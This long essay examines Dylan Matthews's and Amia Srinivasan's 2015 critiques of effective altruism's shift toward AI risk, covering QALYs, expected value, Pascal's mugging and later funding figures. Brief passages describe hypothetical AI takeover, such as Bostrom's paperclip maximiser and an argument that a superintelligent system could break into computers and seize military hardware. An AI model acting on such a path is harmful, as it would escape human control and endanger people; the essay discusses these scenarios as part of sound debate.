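# Two early critiques of effective altruism's turn to AI risk: Dylan Matthews and Amia Srinivasan in 2015

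## Effective altruism in the summer of 2015 and the two articles about it

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how a given amount of money or work can do the most good. Its early members concentrated on global poverty. By 2015 some of them had come to believe that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and that preventing this deserved money and careers too. Two articles that year criticised this turn. In August Dylan Matthews, a journalist at the American news site Vox, reported on a conference of effective altruists in California. In September the philosopher Amia Srinivasan drew on his report in her review of *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books. The book is a guide to the movement's thinking by William MacAskill, a 28-year-old Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders.

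In a later academic paper, *Effective Altruism*, MacAskill describes the movement as a project rather than a set of moral commitments. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, Srinivasan places it closer to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. Much of her review depends on that reading.

### The organisations and their method

The movement began in two places at about the same time. In the United States, two hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities could show that they worked. In Oxford, MacAskill and his friend Toby Ord, then graduate students, resolved to give away everything they earned above a fixed sum (£20,000 a year for MacAskill, £18,000 for Ord). In 2009 they started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their future income.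 By the time of Srinivasan's review, members had pledged more than $400 million in future donations. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity named after the number of hours in an average working life, followed in 2011. The Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford housed both Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours.

Larger sums were also arriving. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, had pledged to give away most of their fortune through a foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures and GiveWell jointly ran the Open Philanthropy Project, which looked for promising causes. In effective altruism, a cause is a broad problem that donors and workers prioritize, such as global poverty, animal welfare or AI risk.

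Choosing among causes and charities requires a way to compare very different kinds of help. MacAskill mainly uses the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or an equivalent longer period in worse health. Each condition has a weight between 0 and 1. In the figures Srinivasan reports, a year with AIDS counts as 0.5 QALYs without antiretroviral drugs and 0.9 with them, and a year of blindness counts as 0.4.

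She works through one comparison. Take a 40-year-old AIDS patient with five years to live. The drugs raise the quality of those five years from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4 × 5 = 2 QALYs, and they add five more years at 0.9, a gain of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. That makes 6.5 QALYs. Now take a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70. A cure would raise the quality of each of his remaining fifty years from 0.4 to 1, and 0.6 × 50 = 30 QALYs. On this measure the cure does more than four times as much good. (The sum leaves out the price, which a donor has to put back. If the cure cost five times as much as the drugs, the same money would do slightly more good if it went on drugs.)

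The weights are open to doubt, since they come from what patients report. Dialysis patients rate their lives at 0.56, while people who do not need dialysis guess 0.39. Dialysis may be less bad than it looks from outside, or, as Srinivasan suggests, it may be so bad that patients forget how much better life was before. MacAskill treats health as a stand-in for what is good and allows that the calculation could include other values.

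The good a person can do depends partly on what other people are already doing, so MacAskill considers marginal value as well as QALYs. Marginal value is the good that one more unit of money or work does. The average doctor in a rich country saves many lives, but one more doctor there saves few because the existing doctors already do most of the life-saving work. MacAskill estimates that a doctor in a very poor country adds about a hundred times as much good as a doctor in Britain.

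He also reasons counterfactually, which means subtracting what would have happened anyway. Suppose a doctor in a poor country saves 300 lives over a 40-year career. If she had turned the job down, someone else would probably have taken it and saved most of the same people, so her contribution is much smaller than 300. MacAskill compares her with a financier who gives $50,000 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies poor families with insecticide-treated bed nets. He estimates that the foundation saves a life for about $3,400. Over 40 years the financier gives $2 million and saves around 580 people who would otherwise have died.

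Effective altruists call this earning to give, and in its early days 80,000 Hours recommended banking to graduates for this reason. The argument was that if a philanthropist did not take the banking job, somebody else would, so any harm the job did would happen regardless. By 2015 MacAskill and his colleagues had partly retreated from this position, conceding that a new recruit may increase the number of bankers rather than just replace one. They now steered people towards quantitative trading, management consulting and technology start-ups.

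When a result is uncertain, effective altruists use its expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. A one-in-ten chance of saving 100 lives has the same expected value as saving ten lives for certain. The probabilities for bed nets rest on field evidence, but nobody had comparable evidence about AI systems that did not yet exist.

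### The groups working on AI risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the concept, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the most detailed case for AI risk, the existential risk from AI systems more capable than people. One of his examples is an AI that manages a factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the Earth and then ever larger chunks of the universe into paperclips. It destroys humanity without malice, because people are in the way of a badly chosen goal that it pursues with great competence.

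Very few people were working on AI risk. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a short survey published in the same month as Matthews's article, lists five organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did mathematical research on making advanced AI safe, had revenue of about $1.24 million in 2014. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had an annual budget of about $1 million. The other three, at Cambridge, Stanford and in Boston, were too new for GiveWell to give a figure. The one in Boston, the Future of Life Institute, had just received $10 million from Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, to pass on to researchers. More than 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million. A notice on the movement's online forum, *July Open Thread*, reported that the institute had distributed $7 million,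 most of it Musk's.

The reasoning in *Doing Good Better* made a field this small attractive, because one more researcher or dollar might make a large difference. The Open Philanthropy Project was looking for work that was "important, tractable and relatively uncrowded", a phrase that MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) quotes to explain why the institute belonged in the movement. GiveWell's staff thought the risks were plausible but many aspects of them highly uncertain, and acknowledged that early work might prove redundant once the danger came closer. They still favoured preparing, because so much was at stake.

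### The conference at Google

The first of three Effective Altruism Global conferences within a month took place at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. The other two followed in Melbourne and Oxford. The organisers' announcement, *Save the date for EA Global in August*, offered a few hundred places at each, for a movement of several thousand people.

The main attraction was a panel on AI with Bostrom, Musk, Nate Soares of MIRI, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook. A photograph that MIRI published also shows Daniel Dewey, another specialist in AI risk, on the stage. Matthews called the panel the "most hyped event" of the weekend, a phrase quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's summary of his article, *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015).

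The programme also covered other causes. Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money towards education, development and renewable energy, gave a featured presentation just before the panel. Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism pointed this out in *Effective altruism is a big tent*, their reply to Matthews. Several speakers discussed animal welfare. Another talk, *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), made the case for poverty work. Its speaker had expected to sit on a panel and wrote the text in the two hours beforehand.

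Accounts of the weekend differ in emphasis. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, an April 2026 essay withdrawing much of his criticism, Matthews remembers that most of his conversations there were about AI risk. Hutchinson and her colleague had replied in 2015 that the people who prioritized AI were a minority, and MIRI had written that most effective altruists worked on other things. These accounts can all be true, since a minority can take the best slot on the programme and dominate conversation, but none of these writers gives a count.

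### Matthews and his article

Matthews came to the conference as a sympathiser. He had written in the Washington Post about people who took well-paid jobs in order to give to global health charities, and he had profiled the Open Philanthropy Project, which has since been renamed and where he now works. He knew that some effective altruists worried about AI, but he still thought of them, in his later words, as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people". Even people who disliked his article considered him a friend of the movement. Ryan Carey, who wrote one of the first rebuttals, *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, said that about half of his favourite journalism on effective altruism was by Matthews. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that Matthews was "firmly underneath the effective-altruist tent", and Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*,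 called him an "effective altruism-sympathetic journalist". The conference had been on the record for reporters, but the organisers changed that rule for later conferences, and Matthews says that he was the reason.

Matthews's Vox article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), was out by 11 August, when the Chronicle of Philanthropy summarised it. In the opening, which the website NextBillion reprinted, Cat Lavigne, one of the organisers, tells the audience that everyone in the room is trying to save the world. Matthews credits GiveWell with pushing philanthropy towards evidence and praises the movement's work on factory farming. He then describes a movement that is very white, very male and full of technology workers, and says that its concerns increasingly reflect their class position and interests. His chief worry is displacement, in which one cause loses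 money, people or attention because another gains them. AI research was becoming more prominent, and several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" beside it. He sets out Bostrom's argument from the 10^52 people who might live in the future, then questions whether AI of the feared kind is possible and whether research would help or make things worse. Attendees answered that even a minute chance of success outweighs everything done for the poor. Matthews replies with Pascal's mugging, a case in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to oblige one to accept an absurd offer. In his version, excerpted in the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), the mugger is a wizard who wants $10 for a spell against human extinction. Matthews also discusses "meta-charity", donations to groups that promote effective altruism itself, and warns that a movement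 can become very good at expanding without being very good at helping anyone. He reports some members' concern that the movement was doing little to become more diverse, and finds hope in the work of the Humane League, an animal charity, for farm animals.

### Srinivasan and her review

Srinivasan wrote from outside the movement, but she discussed MacAskill's book with him at length before publishing her article. Halfway through the book, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity he endorses that gives unconditional cash to poor households in Uganda and Kenya. She mentions the donation in a parenthesis, as evidence that his cheerful style works.

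The review starts from Wittgenstein's remark that philosophy "leaves everything as it is", and from the ambition of MacAskill's generation to do otherwise. Srinivasan introduces the organisations, explains QALYs, marginal value and counterfactual reasoning, and lists some of the book's surprising results, such as that a person who cares about animals should give up eggs before beef. She first criticises the book for not discussing the causes of global inequality and for favouring the language of business. She grants that effective altruists could in principle support radical politics, but doubts that anyone could put numbers on a transformed society. She then turns to the conference, Bostrom's 10^52 future lives and the "robot apocalypse" of her title, and observes that AI risk is a flattering concern for the people in Silicon Valley who pay for the research. Next she raises the institutional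 critique, the objection that effective altruism neglects changes to the political and economic institutions that cause poverty. The rest of the review is moral philosophy. She asks whether effective altruists must do the most good they can or only a fair amount of it, defends the claims of friends and of personal experience against impartial calculation, and ends by complaining that effective altruists think only about what individuals should do.

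Srinivasan relies on Matthews for what happened in Mountain View, writing that talk of existential risk dominated much of the conference "according to Dylan Matthews, who was there". She also quotes an organiser's boast that effective altruism "could be the last social movement we ever need", without saying where she found it. The two articles therefore contain only one eyewitness report, and her agreement with Matthews about the mood of the weekend doesn't corroborate his account. Her explanation of Bostrom's reasoning also closely resembles Matthews's, even in its comparison with preventing a genocide, so she may have taken that from him too.

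## Tiny probabilities and enormous numbers of future lives

Matthews and Srinivasan both attack an argument that puts AI risk ahead of global poverty because of the number of people who might live in the future. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. If humanity learns to travel between the stars and to run human minds on computers, the future could hold 10^52 lives of 100 years each.
2. This estimate has at least a 1 per cent chance of being right, so the expected number of future lives is at least 10^50.
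3. A future life matters as much as a present one.
4. Work on AI can lower the risk of extinction by at least a minute amount, say one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point.
5. People should do whatever has the highest expected value.

On this argument, donors should therefore fund work on AI before bed nets. The numbers come from Bostrom, who was writing about existential risk in general. The people Matthews met in Mountain View applied them to AI.

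One billionth of one billionth is 10^-18 and a percentage point is 10^-2, so the cut in risk is 10^-20. The expected gain is 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives. Yet Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* puts the gain at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, in a sentence that Matthews quotes and Srinivasan paraphrases. A reader asked about the discrepancy on the movement's forum, in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. One reply confirmed 10^30, but nobody there could explain the gap. Bostrom also states his estimate as 10^54 years of life, but counting years instead of lives multiplies the answer by 100 and widens the gap. The 10^20 figure looks like a slip, and correcting it doesn't help the critics, because the larger gain favours the argument even more.

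The argument doesn't need numbers this large. Matthews also gives smaller ones in a passage that Boing Boing (2015) reproduced: about 108 billion people have lived so far, and if humanity lasts another 50 million years, the total will be more like 3 quadrillion. The argument also doesn't require future people to count as much as present people. Carey points out in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* that if each of the next dozen generations mattered only a tenth as much as the present one, together they would still matter more.

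### How large a cut in risk would match bed nets

A donor can calculate how much AI work would have to reduce extinction risk to match the Against Malaria Foundation. At MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 per life saved, $1,000 given to the foundation saves about 0.29 lives. To match that, $1,000 spent on AI work would have to reduce the probability of extinction by 0.29 divided by the number of lives at stake.

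| Lives at stake | Cut needed per $1,000 | Cut needed per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10^50 (Bostrom's estimate at 1 per cent) | 3 × 10^-51 | 3 × 10^-45 |
| 3 × 10^15 (50 million more years) | 10^-16 | 10^-10 |
| 7.3 × 10^9 (people alive in 2015) | 4 × 10^-11 | 4 × 10^-5, or 0.004 percentage points |

Almost any reduction in risk would justify spending $1 billion if 10^50 lives are at stake. If only people alive today are counted, the money has to reduce the risk by 0.004 percentage points, a small effect but one that people can sensibly argue about.

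### The wizard

Matthews's first complaint is that the reasoning proves too much. In the passage excerpted in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, he supposes that the chance the wizard with the $10 spell is telling the truth is only 0.00000000000000001 per cent. Multiplying that by 10^52 lives gives 10^33 expected lives, so by this reasoning you ought to pay. (Matthews gives the figure as 10^32, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.) He thinks an argument that obliges people to pay the wizard cannot be a good reason to neglect the poor.

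Matthews credits this puzzle, Pascal's mugging, to Bostrom, but it began with a 2007 blog post called *Pascal's Mugging* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky started from a formal version of Occam's razor, on which a hypothesis is more probable the shorter the computer program needed to describe it. But a very short description can pick out a very large number. In a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3, one symbol longer, is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes. A mugger who threatens to kill 3↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over five dollars makes the threat enormously larger but his story hardly more complicated, so its probability doesn't fall enough to offset the size of the threat. Yudkowsky was sure that one shouldn't pay but could not say why, and he left the problem to any philosophers who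 might be reading.

Bostrom (2009) rewrote the problem as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a deal. Pascal has 10 livres, worth one happy day to him, and thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger is a magician who keeps his promises. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the money. The expected return is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over his wallet. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom meant to recommend paying.

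A defender of AI work can easily answer the wizard that $10 spent on almost anything else, such as looking for asteroids, is more likely to prevent extinction. That is probably true, but the money would only move from one extinction project to another, and the poor would still get none of it.

Ignoring very small probabilities also has odd consequences. Most people would say that a 99.9 per cent chance of rescuing a billion people is better than the certain rescue of a million. The exchange can be repeated, each time reducing the chance by a thousandth of itself and multiplying the number rescued by 1,000. After about 39,000 exchanges the chance is down to 10^-17. If every exchange was an improvement, the last gamble must be better than the certain rescue. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have proved a more general result. Any theory of how to value risky prospects must have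 one of three unattractive implications: that we should give up a sure good, however large, for a minuscule chance of something enormous; that we should pass up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a minuscule extra risk; or that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Matthews is therefore entitled to refuse the wizard, but refusing commits him to an odd conclusion elsewhere.

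A rule for ignoring small probabilities also gives different results depending on how a decision is divided. Suppose donors disregard any change in risk smaller than one in ten billion. A $1,000 gift that lowers the risk by 4 × 10^-11 then counts for nothing, and so does each of a million such gifts considered separately. Together, though, the gifts lower the risk by 0.004 percentage points and do as much good as the same money spent on bed nets.

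### The invented probabilities

Matthews's other complaint is that the probabilities "are literally just made up", as he writes in a passage quoted in *Stop Adding Zeroes*. Giving $1,000 to MIRI might lower the chance of catastrophe by 10^-17, which would save 10^35 expected lives, or by 10^-66, which would save less than a trillionth of one. The break-even figure of 3 × 10^-51 lies between the two, so on his numbers the decision depends on which is right, and he doubts that anyone understands AI well enough to tell.

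Alexander replies that we can draw it, because nothing of this kind has a probability as low as 10^-66. He imagines a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI. In that second, a tornado lifts him into the air (10^-12), a meteorite hits him (10^-16) and terrorists blow him up (10^-15). Trump and Sanders have also fought a presidential election (10^-4) and tied (10^-2), and the researcher has won the lottery twice running (10^-16). The product of these probabilities is 10^-65. Anyone who says that a donation to MIRI has a 10^-66 chance of success is therefore calling success ten times less likely than all of these events happening together. Alexander thinks that Matthews had a hunch that the charities were not much good and added zeroes until the calculation supported it.

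This rules out 10^-66. The complaint also has a weakness that does not depend on the particular number. Suppose you cannot tell whether the right figure is 10^-17 or 10^-66, but think the smaller one is a million times more likely. Your best estimate is then about 10^-23, since the smaller figure adds almost nothing to the average. That is still far above the break-even point for 10^50 lives. Someone who accepts the other premises therefore cannot reject the conclusion just because they don't know the probability. If only people alive now count, however, even Matthews's generous 10^-17 is about four million times too small to break even.

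The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more principled way to defend very low probabilities. Under what Yudkowsky calls a "leverage penalty", the chance that one person can affect 10^n people is only about 1 in 10^n. For 10^52 lives the penalty is 10^-52, which cancels out the huge number. But Alexander had also asked Matthews about asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant impact, and it is vastly higher than any of these figures. Someone who applied the penalty strictly would have to disbelieve astronomers who reported a deflectable asteroid on course for Earth.

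Alexander's argument has a gap, though. He shows that the chance of a donation preventing a catastrophe cannot be absurdly low, but a donor also needs to subtract the chance that the donation helps to cause one. The difference can be tiny or negative even when neither probability is tiny. If the work might backfire, as Matthews said it might, averaging over one's ignorance no longer guarantees a positive estimate.

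Alexander was less committed to the argument than his reply might suggest. He thought the AI risk movement did not depend on it or use it much, and less than a third of his donations went to reducing existential risk. He admitted he could not justify stopping there and called the limit a "sanity-preserving exception".

### Matthews's four doubts about AI

Carey instead denies that the probabilities are tiny, and he goes through the reasons Matthews had offered for scepticism. Carey counts four, all in a single paragraph.

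Matthews was unsure whether the kind of AI people feared was possible. Carey answered that the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2035 and 2050. When a commenter objected that such forecasts had been wildly wrong before, Carey agreed that they were unreliable but knew of nothing much better. Matthews also doubted that intelligence alone would let a computer dominate people. Carey replied that intelligence gave people dominion over animals, and that a superintelligent system could make money in the markets, break into other computers and take control of military hardware. He added that if AI systems remained tools rather than agents with goals of their own, whoever held the most powerful tool could rule everyone else, which is also a danger. Matthews also asked what it would mean for a machine to be friendly. Carey treated this as a question for the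 researchers to work on, not a reason to doubt the risk.

Carey concluded that Matthews had shown uncertainty and then treated it as near-certainty that the work was useless. He argued that someone unsure of these four propositions should put each near 50 per cent. That seems right, and four even chances multiplied together make one in sixteen, far more than 10^-17. But the propositions concern whether there is a danger, and a donor also has to ask how much of that danger a given sum would remove. One of Carey's commenters said that he had seen good arguments that superhuman AI would be bad for humanity, but much weaker ones that anybody could alter the outcome. Carey conceded that this was the harder question. The best he could cite was some theoretical work, several million dollars in donations, a popular book and meetings with governments.

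Later defenders also tend to skip the question of how much a donation changes the risk. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked for the chance of human extinction within ten years, give answers such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and never one in a sextillion. Those answers estimate only the size of the risk. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* comes closer to the question because it also allows for low odds of success. It argues that the gamble is still an ordinary one when the odds are a few orders of magnitude lower.

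Carey borrows a comparison from Wiblin (2012), *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, to address what a single person can achieve. The chance that one volunteer swings an American presidential election is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People argue about whether campaigning is worth it, but nobody says that the combination of low odds and high stakes makes it absurd. Carey thinks it would take a lot of argument to show that every project on AI risk has much worse odds than that. The comparison establishes that one chance in ten million is a respectable reason to act, but it is weaker evidence that AI work has such a chance. There is no record of averted AI catastrophes, whereas campaigners can look up the vote totals and count the other volunteers.

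Work on AI risk could also make things worse. Matthews could think of little to do about the risk except more AI research, which might bring the catastrophe nearer. Carey answers that the field also does politics, strategy and forecasting, that its technical aim is to speed up work on safety relative to work on raw capability, and that it would be odd if every one of these activities raised the risk. He is right about that, but Matthews's objection requires only that some of them do enough harm to cancel the good done by the rest. In 2016 GiveWell's co-founder Karnofsky, who by then favoured the cause, thought it "would be easy to do harm while trying to do good", for instance by provoking alarmist coverage and then bad regulation. He also noted that Musk was putting much of his time and money into OpenAI, then a non-profit, and its efforts to reduce the risk. OpenAI became one of the leading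 developers of the technology, and people still dispute whether it has made the world safer, which is roughly what Matthews was worried about.

Carey also complains that MIRI had rejected Pascalian arguments years earlier. This is true, but Matthews was reporting what attendees told him. Two commenters under Carey's article supported Matthews's account, one of them a self-described "fellow attendee" who had heard the same reasoning. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalls that most of the MIRI supporters he met between 2007 and 2011 argued from an "infinitesimal chance of success", even though MIRI itself consistently opposed such arguments. Matthews had found a bad argument that people did use, but the main organisations relied on a different one.

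### Funding AI work without the argument

Karnofsky is a useful test case because he always rejected the tiny-probability argument and still ended up funding AI work. When he first heard about AI risk in 2007, he found it fascinating but noticed that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's views, so he inferred that the experts must have strong counterarguments. By 2012 he thought he knew what they were, and he published a long critique of MIRI. One of its main points was that future AI systems would probably be tools and not agents. Matthews raised the same doubt three years later.

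By then Karnofsky had largely abandoned it. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and learned that people in machine learning were mostly uninterested in the subject but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. He had expected them to ignore or ridicule Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but Russell agreed that the problem was real, and the published criticisms seemed weak. Nobody in the field used the argument about tools. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, also suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. He also got to know key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and found that they generally expected to give positive arguments for probabilities of at least 1 or 10 per cent in the scenarios that mattered.

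In May 2016 he announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the Open Philanthropy Project. He put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, and was much surer that it was at least 1 per cent. By "transformative" he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought a catastrophic accident unlikely overall, and he conceded that the technology might be more than a century away. He was still reasoning by expected value, with a low probability of a very large effect. But further evidence could raise or lower that probability, and his own estimate had changed because he had investigated the question.

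In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024), Carl Shulman, who advised Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley, an Oxford philosopher, also set future generations aside. Both are sympathetic to the cause, but they agree with Matthews that the argument from future lives "overshoots". They say it would have governments impose extreme burdens on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept. They ask instead how much Americans should pay to protect themselves.

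They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Using published estimates, they put the risk at about 1.85 per cent over the next decade. They list measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over those ten years and, they argue, lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the measures would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. American agencies value a life saved at $7 million or more when they assess a regulation, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the programme's cost.

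The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. Matthews could fairly say that these numbers are made up too, but they are large enough for readers to dispute using ordinary judgement.

It is also much easier to pass a government's test than to save lives more cheaply than bed nets do. Cutting the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at about $80,000 each, more than 20 times MacAskill's $3,400 for bed nets. With the more hopeful cut of 0.5 points, each life costs $16,000, which is still more than with bed nets. Much of the $400 billion would go on detecting and preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion on AI work. If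 that $10 billion alone lowered the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, it would save lives as cheaply as bed nets do. Shulman and Thornley do not divide the reduction among the three dangers, so their figures don't show whether it would.

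## Whether AI risk suited its supporters and displaced work on poverty

Nobody in 2015 could measure how much a donation to AI work lowered the risk, so donors had to rely on somebody's judgement. Matthews and Srinivasan both suspected that the people making those judgements had something to gain.

### Two charges of self-interest

Matthews's suspicion is about the people. In the Vox article he writes, allowing that he may be overgeneralising, that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research is the best way to save the world. He blames the movement's narrow membership, so the natural remedy would be to recruit more widely. (The Centre for Effective Altruism replied that it already employed someone full-time to work on inclusivity.)

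Srinivasan is suspicious of the method. A calculation about bed nets starts from field evidence and may give an unwelcome answer, but in a calculation about extinction the user supplies the probabilities. Srinivasan worries about the model's "susceptibility to being used to tell us exactly what we want to hear". Her example is Silicon Valley, where Musk, the PayPal founder Peter Thiel and the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn were all funding research on existential risk. Recruiting more widely wouldn't solve this problem, because the hopes of nurses and poets could also influence the probabilities they choose.

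Wiblin began his December 2015 reply to Matthews by disputing the history. He wrote that the first people to worry about AI were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and people who worked across disciplines. He himself had been studying genetics and economics. He said computer scientists came round later and were, if anything, more resistant than people in neighbouring fields. Almost everyone he knew who now worried about AI had first expected to be useful in another cause, such as poverty or factory farming, so they didn't need AI risk to feel important. A commenter added that the money in computing is in companies, so a self-serving programmer would do better to believe in earning to give.

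This is one insider's recollection, without a count, but some independent evidence supports it. GiveWell found that about 60 per cent of its 2015 donors who had given $2,000 or more worked in technology or finance, and these people were paying for bed nets. The figure combines the two industries, and the donors had already chosen GiveWell, but at least a job in technology did not determine which cause a person preferred.

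Wiblin also argued that the belief is unwelcome. Someone who accepts it learns that machines may destroy everything they care about and that there may be nothing to be done. Many people who read the arguments became anxious and despondent, and in the early days most thought themselves unqualified to help. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks people believe in the danger because it cheers them up, but Srinivasan's complaint is a little different. She asks who would not want to believe that their own work has "overwhelming humanitarian significance". Someone can be frightened by AI risk and still be flattered by the thought that their work on it is so important.

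Wiblin's last argument is that a critic who dismisses computer scientists as self-interested and everyone else as uninformed leaves nobody whose opinion could count. If the people most worried about AI were chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors, their lack of a stake in the matter wouldn't make their worry more convincing, because people would say they didn't know enough. He guesses that physicists were among the first to worry about nuclear weapons, and thinks that would have been a poor reason to doubt them.

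The argument works against someone who discounts both groups completely, which Matthews did not do. In his 2026 essay he explains that he had been waiting for big joint statements from mainstream computer scientists, like those climate scientists put out, or for signs that insurers were preparing for a shock. He distrusted enthusiasts at a conference but would have listened to experts outside it. One can also give partial weight to experts with a stake in the question, and more when they speak against their own interest. Russell was warning about the field in which he had made his name, so the charge of self-interest fits him badly.

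An accusation of bias can lower our trust in someone's word, but it doesn't show that their belief is false, and it has no bearing on an argument whose steps a listener can check. A critic who thinks a powerful system with a badly chosen goal would not be dangerous has to say why, whoever first raised the worry. Srinivasan's charge has most force against estimates of how much $1,000 lowers the risk of extinction, because donors cannot check them and have to take somebody's word. It applies equally to sceptics, who can also choose their inputs. Alexander had accused Matthews of doing this by adding zeroes until the calculation gave the result he wanted.

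Wiblin admitted that people worried about AI risk might have a different bias, since people in many periods have wrongly believed they lived at the turning point of history. He saw little use in trading accusations of bias without evidence of how large each bias is, and neither Matthews nor Srinivasan provides such evidence.

### "Rounding error" and the big tent

Matthews feared that AI risk was taking money from work on poverty. If its money came from elsewhere, even a self-serving cause might do the poor no harm. In a passage reprinted by Philanthropy Daily (2015), he explains that the attendees who called global poverty a "rounding error" were referring to Bostrom's numbers. The remark was about relative size, and a person could make it without being callous, but anyone who took it seriously and gave by expected value would give the poor nothing.

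The Centre for Effective Altruism's "big tent" reply rejected the phrase. Hutchinson and her colleague called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of people in poverty. They also argued that relieving hunger and disease has long-term benefits, because healthier people become better educated and more productive, which reduces conflict and permanently raises living standards. This argument gives poverty work some long-term value but no figure to compare with 10^52 lives, so it would not persuade the attendees Matthews had met. The reply was more convincing when it pointed out that GiveWell, Giving What We Can, The Life You Can Save and Charity Science all concentrated on the developing world.

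A commenter under Carey's rebuttal linked the displacement of poverty work to Matthews's complaint about meta-charity, or giving to promote the movement itself. The commenter, who favoured poverty work and had not been at the conference, wrote that organisations led their publicity with poverty to recruit people whom they could then steer towards existential risk or towards recruiting others. Readers could not check this because the commenter declined to name the organisations.

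Jeff Kaufman, who had also given the conference talk *Why Global Poverty?*, thought the AI supporters were wrong. But in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015), he asked what donors to AI work would have done if they had never heard of the movement. He thought most would have spent the money on themselves. A few people had switched from Oxfam to MIRI, he wrote, but many more had joined the movement and sharply increased their giving to poverty charities. He gave no figures. If he is right, driving out the AI supporters would bring the poor very little extra money, and driving newcomers away from the whole movement, as some critics wanted, would deprive them of a good deal.

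### The money since 2015

Displacement can mean that work on poverty received a smaller share of the money, that it received less money than before, or that it received less than it would have without the AI work. Even if the amount grew, the share could have shrunk, and the amount could still have been smaller than it would otherwise have been.

GiveWell has the longest record of amounts. The table combines figures from GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2015*, a forum summary called *GiveWell fundraising up 17% in 2024, driven overwhelmingly by returning donors*, and GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026).

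| Year | Total | From Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $110 million | $70 million | $40 million |
| 2023 | $355 million | $100 million | $255 million |
| 2024 | $415 million | $108 million | $307 million |
| 2025 | $616 million | $100 million | $516 million |

The 2015 figures count money that went to charities, while the later ones count money GiveWell raised, and GiveWell cautions that the two are not directly comparable. It distributed $427 million in 2025. Growth was also less steady than the four rows suggest. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2024* puts that year's total below those of 2021 and 2022, when Open Philanthropy gave more. Still, the change in accounting cannot explain a rise from $40 million to $516 million. Donors other than the movement's largest funder now give GiveWell about thirteen times as much as when Matthews wrote, which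 is roughly what Kaufman would have predicted.

The largest funder's giving followed a different pattern. In 2015 Good Ventures gave $70.4 million to GiveWell's charities and $6.4 million to everything that the Open Philanthropy Project recommended. GiveWell's charities were thus getting more than nine-tenths of this money at the time of the conference, and the displacement that Matthews feared had hardly begun. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Alexander Berger reports in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed over $1 billion that year. GiveWell's share was $100 million, which was less than a tenth of the total and, after inflation, worth about the same as the 2015 gift. Technical research on AI safety alone received $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024.

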